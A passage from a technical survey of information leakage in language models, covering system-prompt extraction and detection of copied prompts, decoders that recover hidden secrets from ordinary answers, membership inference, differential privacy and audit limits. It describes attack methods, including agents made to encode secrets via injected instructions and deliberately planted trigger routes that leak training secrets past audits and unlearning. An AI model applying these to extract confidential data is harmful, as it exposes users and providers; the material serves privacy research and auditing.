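PromptKeeper reduced the attacker's cosine similarity for direct requests on Llama from 91.0 to 73.1, almost the same as the 73.2 without any system prompt. It was less effective against the harmless questions. On Mistral 7B, the other model tested, similarity for these questions fell from 91.5 to 86.8, compared with 83.5 without a prompt, so about 40% of the excess over the no-prompt level remained. Jiang and colleagues label their error margins as standard errors, but some are too large to be standard errors. A standard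 error of 26 points on token F1 over 79 prompts would require far more variation than the 100-point scale allows. If the margins are standard deviations, the remaining gap on Mistral is too large to be due to chance.

### Is a particular prompt in use?

Someone who already suspects what a system prompt contains doesn't need to extract it. They can compare the service's responses with responses from a model that they have given the suspected prompt. Levin and colleagues proposed a test of this kind, called Prompt Detective, in 2025. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe its steps:

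1. Put the same questions to both systems several times each.
2. Turn every response into an embedding, average the embeddings for each system, and compute the cosine similarity of the two averages.
3. For each question, pool the responses from both systems, split them at random into two new groups, and recompute the similarity. Repeat this many times.
4. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a similarity as low as the real one, conclude that the prompts differ.

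This is the shuffling test again, but it shuffles separately for each question so that differences between questions can't be mistaken for differences between prompts.

Kröger and Barkett used it to detect hidden changes to a model's political or religious slant. They added a sentence or two to a neutral system prompt, such as a statement that the assistant is a Christian who believes the Bible is true, and then asked the model five general questions. In some cases they told the model to let its beliefs influence its answers without mentioning them. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, the test flagged 444 of 454 changed prompts and 5 of 196 unchanged ones. The Grok 4 trials all used the same pair of prompts, so they show less about prompts in general than the other trials do.

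The test can show that two prompts differ but not that they match, because a high similarity might mean either that the prompts are the same or that the sample was too small. Averaging also hides some differences. If one prompt makes a model alternate between very warm and very cold replies and another makes every reply neutral, the averages may be the same.

Chen and colleagues tried to show directly that two system prompts match, to help companies find stolen prompts. For each of eight tasks, they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase to act as the stolen copy, and an unrelated prompt from the same field. They ran these on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus and collected 288,000 responses. For each question, they compared the average embeddings of the responses to each prompt. The score is how much closer the suspect prompt's average is to the original's than the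 unrelated prompt's average is.

The metric is AUC, the probability that a question answered under the copy scores higher than one answered under the unrelated prompt, so chance is 0.5. The average AUC was 0.876 when both services ran the same model and 0.725 when they ran different ones. All the responses came from only eight original prompts, so the averages could change considerably with another eight.

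Chen and colleagues conclude that 25 questions with three responses each are enough to detect a copied prompt. They declare a copy if more than half the questions have a positive score. Under a copied prompt, 78.6% of questions do, so the rule would detect more than 99.9% of copies if the 25 questions were independent. But they also say that the score averages about zero for an unrelated prompt. About half the questions would then have positive scores, and the rule would wrongly flag about half of the services that hadn't copied the prompt. Requiring at least 18 positive scores out of 25 would reduce false positives to about 2% and detection to about 85%.

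Asking more questions wouldn't help where the score does no better than chance, or does worse. The AUC was 0.5 or lower in 11 of the 128 combinations of task and models. Five of these came from a legal task in which a loading error had replaced the contracts with reading-comprehension passages, three from summarizing news, and three from labelling the sentiment of a sentence, where outputs are very short. In one of the sentiment cases, a Claude fingerprint tested on GPT-4o mini had an AUC of 0.239. Adding a sentence that asked for a formal academic tone also reduced the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short, structured answers.

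In most of these experiments, the two prompts gave the model different jobs or different beliefs. *You've Changed* (2025) tests a subtler change, in which the inserted text ends by telling the model to ignore it. It compares features of the responses, such as word count, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test needs large samples for some features. In one comparison, a score for analytical style was still close to the detection threshold at 17,600 samples.

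### Secret numbers in ordinary answers

Fairoze and colleagues studied a secret unrelated to the model's task. They put a random number in the system prompt, told the model never to reveal, hint at or encode it, and then made ordinary requests such as "Generate 20 random 2-digit numbers". In April 2026 they collected responses from eight models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The study doesn't cover the newer flagship models that have since replaced most of these.

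In the main experiment, the researchers drew 1,000 random numbers for each model and secret length, and collected ten responses for each number and prompt. They trained small language models as decoders on most of the numbers and tested them on a held-out tenth. None of the eight models revealed its number in 160 attempts at asking directly.

The decoders recovered the two-digit number in every held-out test case from Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the test values had appeared in training, so the decoders only had to recognise the effect of a number they had already seen. This is realistic, because an attacker can train on all 100 values. Training took about 4,000 queries, costing $54 for Opus, all sent to the public model rather than to the victim's assistant.

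For four-digit numbers, the decoders had to generalise to values that were mostly absent from their training data. The best attack on Opus recovered 82% of the numbers exactly. It worked one digit at a time, using prompts that requested random numbers beginning with the digits already guessed. It needed about 200,000 training queries, which cost roughly $5,000. Without this digit-by-digit refinement, recovery was 44%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the refinement reduced recovery from 44% to 23%.

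Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano were much more resistant, though both leaked some information about one- and two-digit numbers. With eight-digit numbers, the decoders identified the first digit more than 30% of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, against a chance rate of 10%. Fairoze and colleagues' report that neither model exceeded chance at four digits or more is therefore too strong for Grok 4.1 Fast. A 30% success rate on one digit raises the chance of guessing the whole number only from one in 100 million to three in 100 million, a difference too small to detect by counting complete matches in 100 numbers.

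### When the decoder is right but unsure

Fairoze and colleagues also report "channel entropy", which they describe as the uncertainty that remains about the secret. For a two-digit number, it should be 6.64 bits if the responses reveal nothing and 0 bits if they reveal everything. The lowest value they found for Opus was 2.06 bits, although the decoders recovered every test number.

The discrepancy arises because the measure is a cross-entropy: the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the decoder gave to the true digit, added up over the digits. Suppose a decoder always gives the correct digit a probability of 0.49 and spreads the rest thinly over the other nine. Its best guess is right every time, but it scores about 1.03 bits per digit, or 2.06 bits for two. In general,

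cross-entropy = H(S|Y) + the decoder's error in its probabilities,

where the second term is a KL divergence and is never negative. A cross-entropy of 2.06 bits therefore shows that at least 6.64 − 2.06 = 4.58 bits leaked, and the true figure may be higher.

The exact matches show that it is higher. By the rule of three, 100 correct guesses out of 100 mean that the error rate is probably below 3%. Fano's inequality then limits the remaining uncertainty to

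h(0.03) + 0.03 · log₂ 99 ≈ 0.39 bits,

so at least 6.25 bits leaked. Selecting the best prompt and decoder after seeing the results makes this slightly optimistic, but it is still much closer to the truth than 4.58.

### What zero matches leave open

For models that seem not to leak, the main limitation is the size of the test set. If a decoder gets none of 100 held-out four-digit numbers right, its true success rate could still be about 3%. That would be 300 times the chance rate of 0.01%, or 8.2 bits of min-entropy leakage.

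Another experiment by Fairoze and colleagues shows that this can happen. They hid a four-digit number among several other numbers in a memory file and tested the decoders on about 990 held-out values. The decoders recovered 0.3% of the numbers from Opus, 30 times the rate expected by chance. A test on only 100 values would have found no matches about three times in four.

Scoring each digit separately is more sensitive, since 100 four-digit numbers provide 400 digits to guess. If a decoder gets 10% of them right, which is the chance rate, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is roughly 7% to 13%. If every digit were equally and independently readable, a decoder with 13% accuracy per digit would get the whole number right 0.13⁴, or 0.029%, of the time. Under that assumption, the upper limit on whole-number accuracy falls from 300 times chance to about three times.

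But that calculation assumes the leak is spread evenly. Suppose instead that 3% of responses reveal the whole number and the rest reveal nothing. The average accuracy per digit would be 0.03 + 0.97 · 0.1 = 12.7%, which is still inside the interval. Per-digit scores can therefore largely rule out a strong, even bias, but not an occasional complete disclosure.

A near-zero score can also result from a decoder that uses the wrong feature of the response. In the main experiment, creative writing and other open-ended requests appeared to leak almost nothing. Fairoze and colleagues then tested 178 real user requests from a public collection of chat logs with single-digit secrets, removing every digit from the responses before decoding. A decoder based on embeddings still identified Opus's secret digit 61% of the time. For GPT-5.4, a decoder based on response length was right 41% of the time, while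 the embedding decoder did no better than chance.

Every model in this follow-up, including GPT-5.4 nano, leaked detectably through at least one such feature. The two Grok models were missing because xAI had retired them. Each score came from 80 test cases, so a decoder needed at least 14 correct answers, or 17.5%, to score significantly above 10%. A leak that raised accuracy to 13% would usually have gone undetected.

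### How avoiding a number reveals it

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the leak comes from what they call suppression. A model that is trying not to reveal 47 tends to leave 47 out of its random numbers, and the gap shows up over many responses. They define suppression as

1 − (rate at which the model produces the secret) / (rate expected by chance),

so a value of 1 means that the secret never appears and 0 means that it appears as often as chance would predict.

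The best evidence comes from contexts that contain several numbers, only one of them secret. In the simplest version, the decoders recovered the protected two-digit number from Gemini 3.1 Pro 54% of the time and the other numbers no more often than chance. Gemini never included the protected number in its lists. Since the other numbers were also in the context, something about the instruction to protect a number must cause the leak.

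Stronger instructions also made some models leak more. The researchers trained a decoder on responses under one confidentiality instruction and tested it on four others. When a long, formal policy forbade revealing the number in any form, the decoder identified 64% of Opus's digits correctly, compared with 43% under the training instruction. A mismatch between training and testing would normally lower the score, so this increase is good evidence of a larger leak. With the instruction "Keep it private", the score was only 5%. That is weaker evidence of a smaller leak, because the number might have affected the responses in a way the decoder hadn't been trained to detect. The test also used only ten held-out numbers. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under all five instructions.

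The comparison between models is less convincing. Suppression and leakage have a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models, but nearly all of it comes from the gap between models that leak a lot and models that leak very little. Among the three that leak a lot, the correlation is 0.5, which is almost meaningless with so few points. Opus leaks more than GPT-5.4 despite suppressing its number slightly less.

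Avoiding the secret also can't account for all of the leak. Suppose a model draws two-digit numbers uniformly at random but always leaves out the secret. Each number it prints reveals log₂(100/99), or 0.0145 bits, because it rules out one of 100 candidates. The prompts that leaked most asked for 20 to 30 numbers, so ten responses contain at most 300 numbers, which together could reveal at most 4.4 bits. Identifying the secret every time takes 6.64 bits. If the decoders achieved their perfect scores from one such prompt, the secret must have changed the lists in other ways too, perhaps by changing which numbers the model chose more often in its place.

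### Stored memories

The same approach works on text. Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 facts about one fictional user, asked it to write routine messages, and trained a decoder to tell from the messages which facts Opus had been given. For comparison, a second language model read the messages and looked for facts stated outright.

The measure was again advantage, here the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. It was 0.319 for the trained decoder and 0.058 for the reader. If a fact is as likely to be present as absent, the decoder would be right 66% of the time and the reader 53%. In one case, Opus wrote an email about an employee's productivity. The email didn't mention two books about adoption that the user had read, but the decoder detected that they were in the context.

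Part of the difference between the two methods arises because the trained decoder classifies facts as present more readily than the reader does. Its false-alarm rate was about 32%, compared with 2.4% for the reader. When the researchers held the decoder to the reader's false-alarm rate, it still detected 14% of the facts that were present, compared with the reader's 8.2%. An attacker who needed to be fairly sure would therefore miss most of the facts. The researchers tested only one user profile, so it is unclear how well the result applies to other people.

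These attacks use only what the model happens to write. Fairoze and colleagues also show that an attacker who can insert instructions into an agent's input can make the agent encode a secret in a harmless-looking feature of its reply.

### Secret words in stories

In their experiment with secret words and short stories, Holtzman and West found a leak without training a decoder. A second copy of the model read two stories, each written with a different one of 15 secret words in the prompt, and had to pick the story that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

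They published the results in May 2026. Three of the seven models are also in Fairoze and colleagues' leaky group. The second column below gives the results for a stronger instruction to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret.

| Writer and reader | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
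| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

Each score is based on about 420 judgements, but these come from only 15 stories, paired in every combination, so one unusual story affects 56 judgements. Treating all 420 as independent gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, but if the reader judges each story consistently, the true standard error is closer to 8 points. The scores above 70% are still strong evidence of a leak. The 41.9% for GPT-5.4 is only about one standard error from chance. Two other word lists gave 41.0% and 32.6% for the same model, so its stories probably point away from the secret, though the evidence is weaker than the published significance level of 0.001.

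A model can also identify secrets in another model's stories more often than the model that wrote them. Opus identified the secrets in DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself. In two families of open models, the leak appeared only in larger versions. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 84%.

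### Why being wrong too often is a leak

GPT-5.4's responses leaked information even though the reader picked the right story only 8.8% of the time (second column). A reader who had learned nothing would score close to 50%. An observer who knows that this reader is usually wrong can choose the other story and be right 91.2% of the time.

Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 1 − h(a) bits for an accuracy of a. This bound is the same for accuracies of 8.8% and 91.2%, so the stories reveal at least 0.57 bits about which of them has the given word. For the same model with the milder instruction, the bound is 0.02 bits. Telling GPT-5.4 to hide the word more carefully made its stories far more informative to someone who knew how to interpret them.

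Avoiding a secret word leaves traces for the same reason as in the lists of numbers. When Sonnet 4.6 was told to avoid all associations with the secret word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse. When the word was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. Someone who has read a few of Sonnet's stories could notice that the lighthouse is missing and guess the word.

The stronger instruction did make the word itself harder to guess. With up to 20 guesses from a single story, the reader identified the word in 45 of 210 trials under the milder instruction and 2 of 210 under the stronger one. This is an improvement if the provider is worried only about someone naming the secret, but not if it promised indistinguishable outputs.

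A score below chance can also be an artefact of the test. In Fairoze and colleagues' experiment with different confidentiality instructions, the decoder for GPT-5.4 nano predicted only 4% to 6% of the held-out digits correctly, where chance is 10%. They call this model's responses "anti-informative", but holding out ten of the 100 possible numbers can produce such a score without any leak. Every digit is equally common in each position across the full set, so digits that are common among the held-out numbers are slightly rare in training. A decoder that finds no signal will favour the digits that were most common in training, which are the least likely to be right in the test. Shuffling the secrets among the training responses, with the same ten numbers held out, would show how far below 10% a decoder scores without any signal.

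### Jokes that seem to hide the word

When Holtzman and West asked for a short joke instead of a story, the reader's accuracy was between 46% and 55% for the five models they tested. They describe this as zero leakage and attribute it to the models' tendency to repeat the same few jokes.

Opus's jokes show why the reader's failure doesn't establish this. For 11 of the 15 secret words, Opus told a joke about why scientists don't trust atoms. For the other four, and in all 15 trials without a secret word, it told one about a man asking a librarian for books on paranoia. Anyone who knew this pattern could tell from the atoms joke that the system prompt almost certainly contained a secret word.

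It is unclear whether the joke also reveals which word Opus has, because there was only one joke per word. If Opus always tells the same joke for the same word, the choice of joke carries 0.84 bits about which of the 15 words it has. If it picks between the two jokes at random whenever it has a secret, the joke carries no information about the word. The reader couldn't have found either pattern, because it looked for a connection in meaning between the word and the joke, and there is none between a violin and an atom. Asking for 100 jokes with each word and counting how often each joke appears would settle the question.

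## How much do responses reveal about private training data?

A company can delete a patient's letter from a system prompt, but if the letter was in the training data, its influence remains in the model's parameters. These are the numbers that training adjusts, and every response depends on them.

An observer may want to know whether a particular letter was in the training set, which is called membership. Membership is a single yes-or-no fact, but it can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on letters about cancer patients, learning that a patient's letter was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. An observer who already knows the letter was there may want a detail from it, such as an account number. A model can leak either kind of information without the other, so an auditor has to measure them separately.

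*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the total amount a model stores about its training records by how much the model helps to compress them. GPT-style models trained on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, or about 2 bits for a record of 1,000 tokens. The total is a poor guide to the leak from any one record, because a model can store far more about some records than others, and even 2 bits would be enough to settle a yes-or-no fact about every record.

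### Why responses can't reveal more than the parameters

To generate a response, the software uses the parameters, the prompt and random numbers that have nothing to do with the training data. Anyone who had the parameters could generate the same responses, and so could learn at least as much from them. In symbols, this is the data-processing inequality,

I(D;Y) ≤ I(D;θ),

where D is the training data, θ the parameters and Y all the responses together. The same holds for Bayes vulnerability and g-leakage.

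This limits the leak however many questions an observer asks. Suppose training is so noisy that even someone with all the parameters could correctly guess whether the letter was in the training data only 51% of the time. An observer who asks 13,500 questions, or a billion, will still be right at most 51% of the time. Every answer brings fresh evidence about a secret in the system prompt, but asking more questions doesn't average out the noise from training, because every answer depends on the same parameters.

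The limit applies only if the parameters are the only way the data can affect the responses. The letter could also affect them if the assistant searches a database that contains it, or if the provider trains a second model on it.

The inequality also means that responses can reveal less about the training data than the parameters do. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on emails from the energy company Enron, with invented texts called canaries mixed in. They had the model write 100,000 new emails, trained a second model on those, and checked whether the second model gave the canaries unusually high probabilities. The new emails revealed which canaries had been in the training data, but much less clearly than the fine-tuned model did.

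### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

If δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure ε-differential privacy. DP-SGD, the usual way to achieve differential privacy in a language model, limits each record's contribution to a training step and adds random noise to the total.

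D and D′ are two rows of a channel table whose columns are the possible trained models. Pure ε-differential privacy keeps the ratio between the two rows' entries to at most e^ε in every column, so the rows are identical if ε is zero. For the yes-or-no model, the largest ratio between the two rows is 0.51/0.49, which corresponds to an ε of 0.04.

Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, prove that if one person's entry has v equally likely values, its min-entropy leakage is at most

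log₂( v · e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) ).

For two values and an ε of 0.04, this is 0.029 bits, exactly what the yes-or-no model leaks. But a small average leak doesn't imply a small ε, as Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010) point out in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*. For example, the chatbot that discloses its pricing plan once in a million conversations has a small average leak, but no finite ε covers it if δ is zero.

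A more detailed version, f-DP, describes the guarantee with a curve. Suppose an observer tests for membership and wrongly reports an absent record as present with probability α. Under f-DP, the observer must miss a present record with probability at least f(α), so the true-positive rate is at most 1 − f(α). For pure ε-differential privacy,

1 − f(α) = min( e^ε · α, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − α) ).

The largest possible advantage (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) is tanh(ε/2), which equals (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

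| ε | Largest advantage | Largest true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.02% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 7.4% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% |

Another common curve is the Gaussian one, which has a parameter μ. Under this guarantee, detecting a record is at least as hard as telling whether a number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1.

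### How much one record can raise a score

Researchers often measure memorization by comparing models trained with and without a record. They choose a score between 0 and 1, such as the average probability the model gives to each correct next token. Counterfactual memorization is the average score of models trained with the record minus the average score of models trained without it.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that under pure ε-differential privacy this difference is at most tanh(ε/2), and that some training procedures reach the limit. Guaranteeing a difference below 0.01 therefore takes an ε of about 0.02.

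The guarantee weakens when the training data repeats a record. Che and colleagues show that the exact limit for an even number k of copies is 1 − e^(−kε/2). At an ε of 0.02, the limit rises from 0.01 for one copy to 0.095 for ten.

Large models have far weaker protection than this. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ for Google's 1-billion-parameter model of the same name. These two numbers alone limit the advantage to 0.76. The true limit is probably much lower, because the two numbers describe only part of the curve. A Gaussian curve with the same ε and δ would limit the advantage to about 0.13.

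VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a fact. Some documents could appear up to seven times in the training mixture, and each copy counts as a separate record. The protection also reduces performance. VaultGemma scores 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B.

In a test on about a million training samples, VaultGemma never continued a 50-token opening with the next 50 tokens of the original, even approximately. By the rule of three, it probably recites fewer than three in a million such samples. But reciting 50 tokens is an extreme form of leakage, and its absence doesn't show that the advantage is as low as 0.01. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found no personal information in the text its models had memorized, although those models lacked VaultGemma's privacy guarantee.

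Che and colleagues also measured memorization directly. They fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open model, at values of ε from 0.05 to 16, and no average difference was larger than 0.006. The theoretical limit was far higher in most settings, so the experiment barely tested the theorem. The strictest test was at ε = 0.05, where the limit was 0.025 and the measured difference was −0.006 (standard error 0.003). Without privacy protection, the difference was 0.552 for texts that appeared eight times but only 0.007 for texts that appeared once, so a measured value below 0.01 does not show that training was private.

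### When the secret is easy to guess

To obtain a detail from a record, such as an account number, an observer has to produce it, not just recognise it. The baseline, κ, is the observer's best chance of including the right answer in a list of m guesses without any help from that record. It takes into account everything else the observer knows, including the rest of the training data. Che and colleagues prove that under f-DP, no method of questioning the model can succeed with probability above

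1 − f(κ).

The number of questions doesn't matter, only the length of the final list.

For pure ε-differential privacy, this limit is at most e^ε · κ. If the secret has a min-entropy of H bits, m guesses succeed blindly with probability at most m · 2^(−H). To keep the chance of extraction below a risk τ of up to one half, it is therefore enough that e^ε · m · 2^(−H) ≤ τ. Taking logarithms gives the condition

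H ≥ ε · log₂ e + log₂(m/τ).

With an ε of 8, one guess and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 11.5 + 6.6, or about 18.2 bits.

| Random secret | Min-entropy (bits) | Extraction limit, ε = 2 | Extraction limit, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 | 0.07% | 30% |
| Six-digit code | 19.9 | 0.0007% | 0.3% |
| Nine-digit number | 29.9 | 0.0000007% | 0.0003% |

The nine-digit number easily meets the condition, but the PIN doesn't. A model with an ε of 8 might not reveal PINs, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out. If all values are equally likely, the condition is exact, because for any secret that doesn't meet it, some ε-differentially private procedure exceeds the risk limit. For a yes-or-no diagnosis with even odds, keeping an observer's accuracy below 51% requires an ε of about 0.02, the same as for the memorization score.

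Guessable secrets also mislead auditors. In one of Che and colleagues' experiments, a system with an ε of 1 held a secret with only 2.5 bits of min-entropy. An observer with four guesses found it 41% of the time, but blind guessing would have worked 35.5% of the time. In another experiment, on Pythia-410M, guessing from the original model's probabilities, without any training on the canaries, reproduced 32% of the canaries below the 9.1-bit threshold and none of the 39 above it. An auditor who plants a short or predictable canary may therefore mistake a lucky guess for memorization.

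### Memorization without extraction, and the reverse

Che and colleagues prove that a memorization score and the chance of extraction can differ completely, in both directions.

Suppose training on a four-token secret makes the model give equal probability to the true token and three decoys at every position. Each true token is now far more probable than it would be without that training, so the memorization score is high. But there are 4⁴, or 256, equally likely strings, so 16 guesses find the secret at most about 6% of the time. A 20-token secret would have about a trillion possible strings. When Che and colleagues built a version of this in Pythia-410M, a membership test detected the secret every time, while 16 guesses found it in 1 of 16 trials.

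A model can reveal a secret from a training record in response to an unrelated input, even if it responds to the record itself as it would to text it wasn't trained on. Common audits miss this leak because they check the probabilities the model assigns to the record's text or ask the model to continue the record's opening.

Che and colleagues fine-tuned two models of this kind, based on Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The models produced the secret at least 98% of the time when given the right input, but almost never when given the record's opening. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best standard membership test detected only 8% to 23% of secrets that were one or two tokens long. It detected at least 94% of 16-token secrets, because the model had also learned how the secret's tokens follow one another. Another test, which trains comparison models and so needs much more computation, detected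 the secrets at every length.

Even that test did no better than chance when the leak was in the software around the model instead of its parameters, though the system still released a 77-bit secret every time it received the right input. Deletion requests failed similarly. The researchers applied methods meant to make a model forget a text until the model passed a standard check, and the secret still came out 81% to 100% of the time.

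These hidden routes were built deliberately by someone who controls the training or the software, and the tests used only 48 planted secrets. The results don't show that ordinary training creates such routes, but they do show that auditing the record's own text can't prove there is no leak when the provider may be careless or dishonest. A differential privacy guarantee for the whole system, including the software, would rule out the 77-bit leak, because at an ε of 8 the chance of extracting such a secret is below 10⁻¹⁹.

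### What membership tests find

A membership inference attack scores each text and predicts that high-scoring texts were in the training set. As with copied prompts, researchers usually report the AUC, which here is the probability that a random text from the training set scores higher than a random text from outside it.

The members and non-members have to be the same kind of text. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier that looked only at which words appeared, and never used the model, identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate.

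Wang and colleagues fixed this by stopping partway through training. They used text the model had already read as members and text it had not yet reached, from the same shuffled dataset, as non-members. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, six published attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013, and none was significantly better than chance. But this test was too imprecise to distinguish an AUC of 0.5 from 0.51, which is what the AUC would be if each text leaked as much about its membership as one answer from the yes-or-no model.

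In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran an attack that used far more computation. They trained more than 4,000 models on different random halves of the data to learn how each text's score changes when it is in the training set. For models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained once on each text, AUCs ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Training on the texts ten times raised the AUC for one model from 0.573 to 0.797.

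Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Even the easiest of these to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so recognising a training text was much easier than making the model produce it.

Fine-tuned models leak much more, because they are often trained on a small dataset several times. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) attacked GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. Their attack uses only the tokens the model fails to predict, and checks whether fine-tuning still raised their probability. It identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Under pure differential privacy, that result would require an ε of at least ln(66.3), or about 4.2.

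Two other papers report high scores for attacks that use only the text a model outputs. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns texts into multiple-choice questions and reports an average AUC of 0.873 over six models, including GPT-4o. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) reports identifying 42% of members, the texts that were in the training data, at a 5% false-positive rate, averaged over GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. These results are hard to interpret because the companies don't publish their training data. An outsider can't be sure which texts are members, and any other difference between the supposed members and non-members could raise the score.

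### Does a score near chance mean a small leak?

There is a good case that responses reveal little about individual training texts when a model has read each text about once. Wang and colleagues' six attacks, which use different signals, all fail on a fair comparison. Hayes and colleagues' attack stays below an AUC of 0.7 in these conditions, and doubling its comparison models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so the attack was probably near its limit. Larger datasets also leave less capacity for each record. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models train on too much data for anyone to detect the average record reliably.

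A leak can look small because the test is weak. On the same fine-tuned GPT-2, an earlier attack identified 17.5% of training-set members, while the attack by Ilić and colleagues identified 66.3%. An auditor using the earlier attack would have missed most of the leak.

The choice of canary matters as much. Mitchell and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B with very weak privacy noise and tested several kinds of canary, including real emails, random tokens and filled-in templates. They defined a worrying leak as catching 75% of members at a 25% false-positive rate. Only canaries that a language model had written at high temperature reached that threshold, so an audit using any of the other kinds would have passed the model.

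Averages can also hide severe leakage from a few records. If a model perfectly memorizes one record in a thousand and its outputs reveal nothing about the rest, the AUC is 0.5005, while random guessing gives 0.5.

A near-chance attack score on a fair comparison is decent evidence that the average record in a large training set leaks little when the model trains on it only once. It is weak evidence about any particular record, and even weaker for fine-tuned models, where better attacks have repeatedly found leaks that earlier attacks missed.

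It also doesn't cover larger groups of records. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that signals too weak to identify one text become much easier to detect when combined across a dataset. Suppose a publisher's articles have an AUC of 0.51, with bell-shaped scores. Comparing 10,000 of them with 10,000 similar unseen articles would give a difference of about 2.5 standard errors, enough to suggest that the model trained on the collection.

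Similar unseen articles are hard to find. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) propose using random strings that already appear in training data, such as the hashes that identify software versions. An auditor can generate any number of new strings by the same rule and check whether the model assigns the highest probability to the real one. With 99 new strings and no leakage, the real one ranks first exactly 1% of the time. These strings also have far more min-entropy than Che and colleagues' condition requires. However, a model may memorize a hash more or less readily than a sentence about a patient.

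Audits become less informative as privacy improves. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, designed canaries for image classifiers that were easier to detect than earlier ones, but the improvement became unreliable at an ε of 1 because the noise obscured the signal. At an ε of 0.02, which is 50 times smaller, reliably detecting an advantage of 0.01 could take about 39,000 canaries in the training data and as many outside it, even with the best possible attack. Mitchell and colleagues used 3,000 of each, enough to detect an advantage of about 0.036.

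## What would a certificate of near-zero leakage have to show?

A certificate is a statement, backed by a proof or a stated level of confidence, that leakage is below a given limit under declared conditions. Differential privacy can provide one for training data. For a secret in a model's context, a provider is more likely to have only a negative audit, in which testers tried to extract the secret and failed.

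### What the auditor has to cover

| A certificate has to cover | A negative audit usually covers |
|---|---|
| Every possible secret, with a stated prior or the worst one | A few secrets that the testers planted |
| Every prompt an observer can send | The prompts the testers thought of |
| The decoding settings, software and hardware in use | One configuration, perhaps not the deployed one |
| All the responses that observers can collect | One response or conversation at a time |
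| A measure that matches the provider's promise | Whether the secret appeared in the text |
| Every decoder an observer might build | One judge, or a few trained decoders |

Any of these gaps can hide a leak. For example, testers who use greedy decoding will miss anything that the deployed model prints only occasionally at a higher temperature.

The last row is easy to overlook. Fairoze and colleagues found that their decoders for the leakiest models stopped improving after 200 to 400 training secrets, and took this as a sign that the channel was now limiting the decoders' performance. The plateau shows that more data wouldn't help that type of decoder much, but another type might still do better. For example, response length revealed GPT-5.4's secret digit when embeddings didn't.

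### Finding a leak and proving there is none

The gap in prompts is the hardest to close. Feng and Stiller (2026) work out how hard in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. They assume that prompts and responses have a maximum length, and that the auditor has a complete description of the model and a judge, a program that decides whether a response counts as a leak.

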